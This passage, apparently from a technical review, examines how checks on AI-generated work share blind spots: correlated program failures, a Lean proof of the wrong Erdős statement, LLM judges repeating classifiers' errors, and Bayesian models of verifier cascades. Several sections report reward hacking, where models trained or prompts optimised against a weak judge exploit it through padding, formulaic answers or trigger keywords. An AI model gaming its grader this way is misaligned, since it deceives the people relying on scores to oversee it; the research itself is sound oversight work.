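| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, different languages helped somewhat, and different prompts hardly mattered. The choice of models also made a large difference. Votes of five drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models with the least overlap, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. Despite such gains, no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

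Programs with different patterns of failure can also share a common cause. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, which required tracing how values connect across a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these programs made the same mistake of using overall properties, such as the grid's size, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A test set on which they happened to fail differently would have made them look more diverse than they were.

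Most of the twelve models are small or old by late 2026, and stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of the other models. But programs from the same model tended to fail together even when the model was strong, which is a concern for a search that takes both its candidates and its comparison program from one model.

### When the reference has the mistake

In both Knight–Leveson experiments, the screen and the million-case campaign used the same reference program. The campaign was much better at finding programs that disagreed with the reference. A program with the 2026 circle fault fails on about 419 inputs in a million, so 200 random cases will catch it only 8% of the time, while a million will almost certainly catch it.

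The counts suggest that 16 of the 18 versions with the circle mistake had no other fault that showed up in the campaign. If the reference had contained the same mistake, these 16 would have passed a million cases without a failure, while the 30 versions that handled the circles correctly would each have recorded at least 419 failures. The screen would also have rejected about 8% of correct programs because they gave the right answer where the reference was wrong. As in the parcel example, running more cases would not have exposed the mistake.

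Ron and colleagues had checked their reference program with 82 unit tests, and Knight and Leveson's had been tested on several million cases and reviewed line by line. These checks find coding mistakes but can miss a misreading of the specification that the testers and reviewers share.

Separately written versions can help here, even without a vote. If 30 programs agree and contradict the reference on the same 419 inputs, someone should check the reference. Ron and colleagues suggest using shared failures to find ambiguous clauses in the specification automatically. This works only if some versions differ from the reference.

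### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker doesn't need a reference program, but someone still has to write down what the proof should establish. In the proof language Lean, that statement is written as code. Lean checks every step from the permitted axioms to the statement, but it can't check whether the statement expresses the intended question.

In late November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been listed as open for nearly 30 years. In the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned that someone should first check that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the collection, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The proof was correct, but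 it settled the easier version and appeared to leave open the harder one, from the original 1996 paper.

The problem concerns writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of given bases, for example 3, 4 and 7. The easier version counts 1 as a power of each base, so the list of available numbers begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Such lists are covered by a known result, Brown's criterion. Every positive whole number is a sum of entries from a list in increasing order if the list starts with 1 and no number exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1. The harder version excludes the 1s, so the list starts 3, 4, 7 and the criterion no longer applies.

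The mistake seems to have entered before anyone used Lean. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Erdős had left out a key hypothesis when he restated the problem. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on it, considered the Lean statement faithful to the text on the website, and slightly stronger. So the proof was valid and the Lean code matched its source, but the statement did not match the 1996 question. More checking of the proof could not have revealed this, but Bloom could tell because he knew the original paper.

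Other problems also have a gap between the formal statement and the intended question. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reviews a later attempt in which an AI agent worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. In one of the others, the answer depended on the definition of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the statement remained open under a third.

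Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker called Comparator for their own benchmark of 68 open conjectures. It accepts a proof only if the proved statement, and every definition it depends on, is identical to a trusted copy, so proving a merely similar statement is not enough. The trusted copies of 50 conjectures come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of problems stated in Lean, and an automated system wrote the other 18. Comparator cannot detect an error in a trusted copy, so Bloom himself compared each of the 18 machine-written statements with the original problem.

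## Cheap classifiers and language-model judges that make the same mistakes

Reference programs and proof checkers can't score essays, prompts or answers to medical questions, so searches for such candidates usually rely on LLM judges, and a cheaper judge can serve as the screen. Experiments so far have found that the two judges often make the same mistakes, even when they work differently.

### Two classifiers and three language models

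Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two *decision models* as cheap judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. A decision model is a classifier that reads a text and a question about it, then returns a probability for each permitted answer. It does not write text or reason step by step before answering. The two models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, an open reproduction of Jev.

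The LLM judges were fast, lower-priced models from three companies: GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All three graded the same 5,003 items. Each item pairs one piece of writing with one criterion from a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. The items came from seven public benchmarks with human grades and formed nine panels. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, one for chemistry answers and one for a chatbot's replies about health. The other seven mostly used graded scales and covered learners' essays, dialogues, assistants' replies and long answers to questions.

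Jev graded all nine panels in 29 seconds for about six cents. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 14 to 105 minutes. Accuracy was often similar. In 27 comparisons (three language models on nine panels), Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. On cost and accuracy, either Jev or the Decider would make a good screen.

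### The same wrong answers

To see whether the errors coincided, Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven graded panels, or 84 per model. Three language models judged the same items, giving 252 verdicts on each decision model's errors. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) and the Decider's in 218 of 252 (86.5%).

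The language models would repeat some errors by chance, especially if all the judges are strict. The baseline is how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human grade. At that rate, the language models would repeat 50.3% of Jev's errors and 47.9% of the Decider's. A general tendency to grade low would also raise the baseline, so it can't explain the difference between the observed and baseline rates.

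Paying more for the language models made little difference. With high reasoning effort, they repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors. When a higher-priced model from each company was used, the models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors (52.0% expected) and 79.8% of the Decider's (47.8% expected).

### Why a cascade needs different errors

Rao and Callison-Burch also used the recorded verdicts to calculate how the judges would have performed as a cascade. In their cascades, the decision model's answer stands wherever its confidence is above a threshold, and a language model grades the remaining items, rather than the items that pass the first check.

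Suppose a cheap judge and a costly judge would each get 200 of 1,000 items wrong. In a cascade, the cheap judge decides the 500 items it is most confident about, including 50 of its errors, and the costly judge grades the other 500. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the costly judge gets about 100 of its 500 wrong, and the cascade makes about 150 errors, compared with 200 for either judge alone. If both judges make exactly the same errors, the costly judge gets 150 of its 500 wrong, and the cascade makes 200 errors. The cascade still halves the number of costly judgments, but it is no more accurate than either judge alone.

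A cascade can therefore beat its final judge only on items that the first-stage judge keeps and gets right but the final judge would get wrong. With Jev as the first stage, the best cascade on each graded panel had at most 14 such items. Jev's confident answers were more often correct on six of the seven graded panels. But the language models were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident, and a cascade keeps those confident answers.

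In runs with the fast language models, cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. That figure overstates the gain because it uses the best threshold for the same items on which the gain was measured. In the main run, when the researchers set the threshold on half of the submissions and tested it on the other half, cascades starting with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels.

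Cascades starting with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points, largely because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine panels. More impressively, on seven panels a cascade starting with Jev matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

### Are they really errors?

These results treat the human grades as correct, which is doubtful for some items. On the panels with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. A language model that gives the same answer as Jev on such an item may be giving a defensible grade.

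The raters may also have followed conventions that aren't in the criteria. In the essay panel, 36.3% of items had human grades in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the language models placed at most 4.2% there. Nearly half of the human grades were averages that fell exactly between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. But missing conventions don't explain everything, because the Decider was given the same criteria and, in one of its modes, was 51.0% accurate on the essays, close to the raters' 51.4% when compared with each other.

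Other possible causes are overly literal reading, a tendency to avoid top grades, and shared training data. For instance, the Decider's training code uses a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label some examples. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

On six of the seven graded panels, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than the raters did. Many of the shared errors are therefore probably grades that were too low, which in a search would mean rejecting good candidates rather than passing flawed ones. The results show that a very different design did not produce different errors, but they don't show how often both kinds of judge would pass the same flawed candidate.

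### Judges from different companies

A common precaution is to choose the second judge from a different company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Excluding questions that either model got right prevents two accurate models from seeming similar just because both are usually right.

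On the first leaderboard, Helm, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose among those at random. They did so 60% of the time on average. On the second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Part of the excess is probably because some wrong options would look plausible to anyone.

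Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. In the published regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agree on wrong answers more often than an average pair, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5.0 on Hugging Face. On Helm, therefore, picking two strong models raises this agreement far more than picking models from different companies lowers it.

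Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between capability and shared mistakes with a different measure, called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each gives to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. For example, suppose two models are each 90% accurate on questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 0.3% of the time (10% of 10%, divided by three), so expected agreement is 81.3%. If the models actually agree 90% of the time, κ is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. κ is 0 when the models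 agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 when they always agree.

Goel and colleagues had nine language-model judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the analysis controlled for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

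Kim and colleagues explain that a judge relying on its own answer will accept a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. In a search, a judge will therefore tend to be too lenient if it resembles the model that writes the candidates, which can happen even when the two models come from different companies.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Another precaution is to take the majority vote of a panel of judges. Three studies from 2026 estimated how many independent judges such a panel is equivalent to. They used the formula that Ma and colleagues applied to tests, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where *n* is now the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors.

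In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges picked the better of two responses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *SynthAVE* (2026), judges checked labels for products in online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
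|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judge configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The last column describes how much information an average of the votes contains. It doesn't mean that three or four good judges could replace the ten, and it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

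In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was right about as often as the best single judge (72.0% versus 71.8%). Many of the items are debatable, because they came from a dataset built to study disagreement between people. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

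The benefit of adding another company's model varied between studies. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 independent judges, less than the original nine were worth. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a family already in use.

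### Strong judges and weak judges

The three strongest judges in the table had the most correlated errors, but they also made few errors. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs of responses, while the small open-weight models averaged about 66% when they compared two responses directly. The formula for two checks that overlap can combine both facts. These estimates use the average accuracy and correlation that Hossain and colleagues report for each kind of pair:

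| Two judges | Error rates | Error correlation | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong, from different companies | 8% and 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 6% |
| Both small and open-weight | 34% and 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 36% |
| One of each | 8% and 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 35% |

If two strong judges made independent errors, both would be wrong on only 0.6% of the pairs. But their errors have a correlation of 0.56, so the second judge catches less than half of the first one's errors. The weak judge catches slightly more of them because its errors are almost unrelated to the strong judge's, but it disagrees with the strong judge on about a third of the pairs, and the strong judge is right on most of those. A weak second judge is therefore useful only if something else can settle many disagreements.

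Switching to a model from a different company changes the correlation much less than changing the capability did here. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models accept. Most of the comparisons used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

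Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because false agreement also depends on how often each model is wrong. If two judges each accept 30% of false claims and their error correlation is 0.36, they will both accept 16.6% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 14.5%. Replacing one judge with one that accepts only 15% of false claims, while the correlation stays at 0.36, reduces it to 10.4%.

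False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so which two models were paired mattered much more than whether they came from the same family. Using probes instead of the models' written answers also lowered false agreement, from 13.3% to 9.1%. Gorbett and colleagues attribute this drop entirely to better accuracy, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

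### A checker and a judge that err in opposite directions

Two checks are more likely to have different blind spots if they use different evidence, for example if one reads a GPU kernel and the other runs it. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two such graders for mathematics. The first is a symbolic checker that extracts the final answer from a response, parses it, and uses computer algebra to test whether it equals the reference answer. The second is an LLM judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads the response and the reference answer.

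Of 400 responses, both graders accepted 217 and both rejected 124. The judge accepted the other 59, but the checker rejected them. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 997 responses with a much stronger judge, GPT-5.5, it accepted 127 responses that the checker rejected and rejected one that the checker accepted.

The pattern alone doesn't show which grader was right, so one of the researchers examined 40 of the 127 disagreements without seeing either verdict, and could settle 34. In 22 of these, the checker had failed to parse an answer, and in 21 of those 22, the response was correct or the reference answer was defective. For example, the response might give the right value in a different algebraic form. In another nine cases, the response had no marked final answer. The judge was wrong in eight of those, because it gave credit for reasoning that stopped partway through.

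Extrapolation to all 127 disagreements attributes about 68% to errors in the checker or the reference answer and about 32% to errors by the judge. The checker's mistakes in this sample are mostly false rejections, and the judge's are false acceptances. If a search used the judge as its screen and the checker as its final verifier, the checker would reject the unfinished answers that the judge let through. It would also reject some good candidates, since the checker or the reference answer was wrong on about 8.7% of all 997 responses. A person could recover many of these candidates by reviewing the disagreements, which made up 13% of the responses.

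The two graders still share the reference answer, so a response that repeats an error in it can pass both. Wang and colleagues found ten defective reference answers in their set of 354 problems. Most were garbled or incomplete, but two gave a wrong value.

### When a search optimises against one judge

The comparisons so far used fixed items, but a few experiments have optimised prompts or models against one judge and then graded the results with a different judge.

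In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions. An optimiser rewrote the prompt over six rounds, using feedback from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a stricter one (DeepSeek-V3). Both judges then graded answers to 2,541 new questions. The table gives the gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

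| Model answering the questions | Optimised with Qwen: gain according to Qwen | Optimised with Qwen: gain according to DeepSeek | Optimised with DeepSeek: gain according to DeepSeek | Optimised with DeepSeek: gain according to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
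| Average | 5.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

About 73% of the average gain from optimising with DeepSeek remained when Qwen graded the answers. The average gain from optimising with Qwen was larger when DeepSeek graded the answers than when Qwen did. The two judges use the scale differently, so these comparisons are rough, but every gain stayed positive. Elganayni and colleagues found that the strict judge's feedback led to narrow instructions, such as which article of the criminal code to apply in a defamation case. The lenient judge's feedback led to general advice on structuring an answer, which another judge was more likely to reward.

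Other short optimisations give similar results:

- *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) compared ten prompts from its own method with ten from a rival method. Its prompts were ahead by 0.18 points according to the judge that had guided the search, and they stayed ahead under every judge from another family.
- In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), models trained with GPT-5.4 as the judge kept their ranking when Claude and Gemini models graded them, although the scores changed.
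- *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a gain of 0.069 according to judges from the family used in the search and 0.129 according to Claude Opus 4.8, on only 12 tasks.

By contrast, long training against a weak judge kept raising that judge's score after a more expensive judge's score had begun to fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring every answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, both graded the model's answers to a separate benchmark. Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. When the team trained on science questions instead, Claude's score fell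 from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

The later gain disappeared entirely when a different judge scored the answers. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two curves, but not why one fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the answers had also become more uniform and formulaic, which suggests that the model was exploiting its judge.

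Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the exploitation directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models against either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the answers every 25 steps. Each time, they calculated the share of the criteria newly counted as met by the training judge that all three panel models rejected.

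| Training judge | Medical: new credits rejected by the panel | Science: new credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A test on fixed answers would have given little warning that most new credits would be wrong by the end of training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of all the medical criteria, though that share isn't directly comparable with the ones in the table, which count only new credits.

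The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, but they were of the same kinds and in almost the same proportions. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or made a related point instead. If the weaker judge were the screen and the stronger one the final verifier, the verifier would probably catch most of the screen's mistakes, but a long search could still favour the kinds of answer that both wrongly accept.

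Picking the best of several candidates can inflate scores even without training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges from several model families scored 1,920 programs, 16 for each problem, with unit tests as the ground truth. When Llama and Mistral judges picked the best of 16, changing one word to make a strict instruction lenient moved them from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a prompt optimiser found keywords that its judge responded to, and the score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without a real improvement.

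### Different judges with the same rubric

A gain that holds up under a different judge can still be an exploit if every judge uses the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with answers from the original model. Using the rubric, a panel of three models from three companies preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts.

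The judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material, even if some of it was wrong. LLM judges supplied both sets of preferences, so neither is a substitute for a doctor's opinion. But the three companies' models agreed with each other both times, and their preference reversed only when the rubric was removed.

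## How much assurance correlated checks give, and how to measure their overlap

Two checks can fail together even when they share no rubric or similar source of error, simply because some flaws are harder to catch than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for separately written programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. The same mathematics applies to checks.

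### Flaws that are hard for every check

Suppose a search produces 100 flawed candidates. Half have a flaw that is easy to detect, which a check misses 10% of the time, and half have one that is hard to detect, which it misses 50% of the time. On average, the check misses 30% of the flawed candidates. A second check of the same kind, run separately, has the same two miss rates.

If the checks were independent over the whole batch, 30% of 30% would pass both, which is 9 candidates. The actual average is 13. Of the 50 candidates with easy flaws, 10% of 10% pass both checks, or 0.5 on average. Of the 50 with hard flaws, 50% of 50% pass both, or 12.5 on average.

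Neither check influences the other, and for any one flaw their verdicts are independent. The four extra candidates get through because a flawed candidate that passes the first check probably has a hard-to-detect flaw, which the second check is also likely to miss.

Write *θ* for the probability that a check misses a particular flaw, and E[ ] for an average over all the flawed candidates. The result of Eckhardt and Lee is then

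P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, the squared mean is 0.09 and the variance is 0.04, so their sum is 0.13. In the original version, *θ* is the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input.

A variance is never negative, so two checks of the same kind can at best be independent, and they are independent only if every flaw is equally hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, and pointed out that a low failure rate does not imply independence. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. Independent pairs of programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but these pairs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often, because all the failures fall on the same 1% of inputs. Uneven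 difficulty would also explain the joint failures of the AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested.

### Checks of different kinds

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each has its own *θ*. For two checks A and B,

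P(both miss) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the flaws that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose the second check in the example misses 50% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. It still misses 30% on average, but now only 5 of the 100 candidates pass both checks, compared with 9 under independence. The covariance is the correction term in the earlier formula for two checks, so these models explain where that term comes from.

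*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied both models to the search for faults in a single program. Its data came from an experiment with two simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. One group of 27 students looked for the faults by reading the code, and another group of 36 by testing. The experiment measured the share of each group that missed each fault. Multiplying those shares for each fault and averaging over the faults gives the chance that two people both miss a fault.

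| Two people looking for the same faults | Faults both miss, program 1 | Faults both miss, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In program 2 the covariance was negative. For example, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the readers missed another. In program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, but a mixed pair still missed fewer faults than two people using the same method. Testers missed 48% of the faults over both programs and readers missed 43%, yet adding a tester to a reader helped more than adding a second reader.

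Sixteen faults are a small sample, so the half-point gap from independence in program 1 could easily be noise. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in advance for a real application, and concluded that anyone who relies on two versions has to measure how dependent they are.

### Adding more checks of the same kind

People who distrust one check often add several more, for example by asking an LLM judge five times and accepting a candidate only if it passes every time. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, works out what this gains if the checks are independent. The odds that an accepted candidate is sound are the number of sound candidates divided by the number of flawed ones. By Bayes' theorem, each check multiplies these odds by

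(share of sound candidates it passes) ÷ (share of flawed candidates it passes)

If half of the candidates are sound, the odds that any one of them is sound start at 1 to 1. Passing a check that accepts every sound candidate and 30% of the flawed ones multiplies those odds by 3.3. After five such checks, if they are independent, the odds are above 400 to 1, and 99.8% of the accepted candidates are sound.

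This calculation assumes that the fifth check catches the same share of the remaining flaws as the first check caught of the original ones. In the example with 100 flawed candidates, the first check passes 5 with easy flaws and 25 with hard flaws, so hard flaws rise from half of the batch to five sixths. The second check passes 13 of those 30, or 43%. The third passes 48% of what reaches it, and later checks approach 50%. Each check removes a larger share of the easy flaws than of the hard ones, so the next check receives a higher proportion of the flaws that checks of this kind tend to miss.

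Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a correction of the Odds Law. Each flawed candidate has its own false-acceptance rate *α*, the probability that a check of the given kind passes it. The candidate then passes *k* checks with probability α^k. Averaged over all flawed candidates, this is E[α^k], which statisticians call the *k*-th moment of *α*. If a share *p* of the candidates is sound and the checks reject none of those, Bayes' theorem gives the reliability, meaning the share of accepted candidates that are sound:

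reliability after k checks = p / (p + (1 − p) × E[α^k])

For *k* = 2, the moment is the squared mean plus the variance, as in Eckhardt and Lee. If all flawed candidates have the same *α*, the formula reduces to the Odds Law.

To get numbers, Han lets *α* follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The table assumes that half of the candidates are sound, that the mean false-acceptance rate is 30%, and that two checks' verdicts on flawed candidates have a correlation of 0.3. The last column follows from the same distribution.

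| Checks | Reliability if independent | Reliability with correlation 0.3 | Last check's miss rate on the flawed candidates that reach it, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

The two calculations agree on the first check but diverge quickly after that. After five checks, 4.7% of accepted candidates are flawed, about 20 times as many as independence predicts. After ten checks, the factor is about 3,000. Going from five checks to ten improves the odds that an accepted candidate is sound only 2.7-fold, compared with about 400-fold if the checks were independent.

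A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. Several of the judge panels described earlier had higher correlations, though those figures covered all of the judges' errors, not just false acceptances.

### The ceiling set by a shared blind spot

In the table, reliability still creeps towards 100%, because no flaw is completely invisible to the checks. Now suppose that every check of this kind passes a share *s* of the flawed candidates without fail. However many checks there are, E[α^k] cannot fall below *s*, so

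highest possible reliability = p / (p + (1 − p) × s)

If half of the candidates are sound and the checks never catch 10% of the flawed ones, at most 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, of the candidates that pass will be sound. Adding more checks of the same kind would not raise this limit.

The limit depends on the candidates as well as the checks. In the earlier batch of 1,000, where 800 were sound, a blind spot covering 10% of the flawed candidates would limit reliability to 800/820, or 97.6%. If only half of the candidates are sound, the same blind spot lowers the limit to 91%. If a search then generates new candidates from those in the blind spot until *s* rises from 10% to 50%, with half of the candidates still sound, the limit drops to 67%.

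There is little evidence on how large *s* is in practice. Han cites tests by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, even though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. That figure includes errors that a second attempt might catch, so *s* could be much smaller.

### When more checks make things worse

Real checks also reject some sound candidates. Let *β* be the probability that a check passes a particular sound candidate, and *α* the same probability for a flawed one. After a candidate passes *k* checks, the odds that it is sound are the original odds multiplied by E[β^k]/E[α^k]. If the checks pass sound candidates more often than flawed ones, the first check always raises these odds, but each later check is guaranteed to raise them further only if the checks are independent.

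In Han's example, the checks pass 67% of sound candidates on average and, as before, 30% of flawed ones. Half of the candidates are sound at the start. Reliability is 69.0% after one check and peaks at 78.7% after five. It then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty, while the independence formula predicts nearly 100%.

From the sixth check on, each check removes a larger share of the remaining sound candidates than of the remaining flawed ones. The flawed candidates that survive to that point are those that this kind of check almost always passes, and the sixth check passes 78% of them. It passes only 76% of the surviving sound candidates, because few sound candidates in this example are almost certain to pass. After twenty checks, only about 1% of the sound candidates remain.

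Replacements for rejected candidates go through the same checks, so the accepted ones contain the same mixture of sound and flawed candidates. Han's suggestion that generating replacements avoids this loss of reliability and only requires extra computing therefore seems wrong.

A cascade of two or three stages would not reach the turning point in this example. The danger is greater for a system that asks a judge the same question many times and requires every answer to be favourable.

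### How far the model applies

Han has tested the theory only on synthetic data. In each test, Han drew 4,000 cases from the model itself, and the estimation methods recovered the values used to generate them. For instance, a curve fitted to eight verdicts per case predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, when the true value was 95.3%. This shows that the estimates work if the model is right, but real checks may not behave like the model.

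The model also treats all checks as interchangeable, since each flawed candidate has one value of *α* that applies to every check. This is reasonable for repeated answers from one LLM judge, and perhaps for judges from one family. But a screen and a final verifier differ by design, so a flaw that nearly always passes one may never pass the other. For example, the exact check on the MAX-k-CUT gadgets could not share a blind spot with the fast verifier.

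Littlewood and Miller's formula is the right one for a screen followed by a different final verifier. Its covariance term can't be worked out from the design of the two checks, so it has to be measured.

### Measuring the overlap in a real cascade

The measurement takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of candidates from the search, including some that the screen rejected.
2. Find out which of them are flawed, using something other than the two checks.
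3. Run both checks on every flawed candidate, whatever the screen's verdict was.
4. Count how many pass both checks, only the screen, only the verifier, or neither.

The candidates have to come from the search itself because, as described earlier, miss rates on ordinary errors poorly predict miss rates on the flaws that a search exploits. Han sets the same requirement for estimating *α*.

The second step is the hardest. If the two checks' verdicts also served as the labels, every candidate in the shared blind spot would count as sound, and the measured overlap would be zero. The labels need a source without that blind spot, such as a person who reads the candidates carefully or an exact check too slow for everyday use. The CacheCraft team, for example, found the candidates that kept the whole cache only by inspection.

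Suppose the sample contains 200 flawed candidates, as in the first worked example, and the counts come out as follows:

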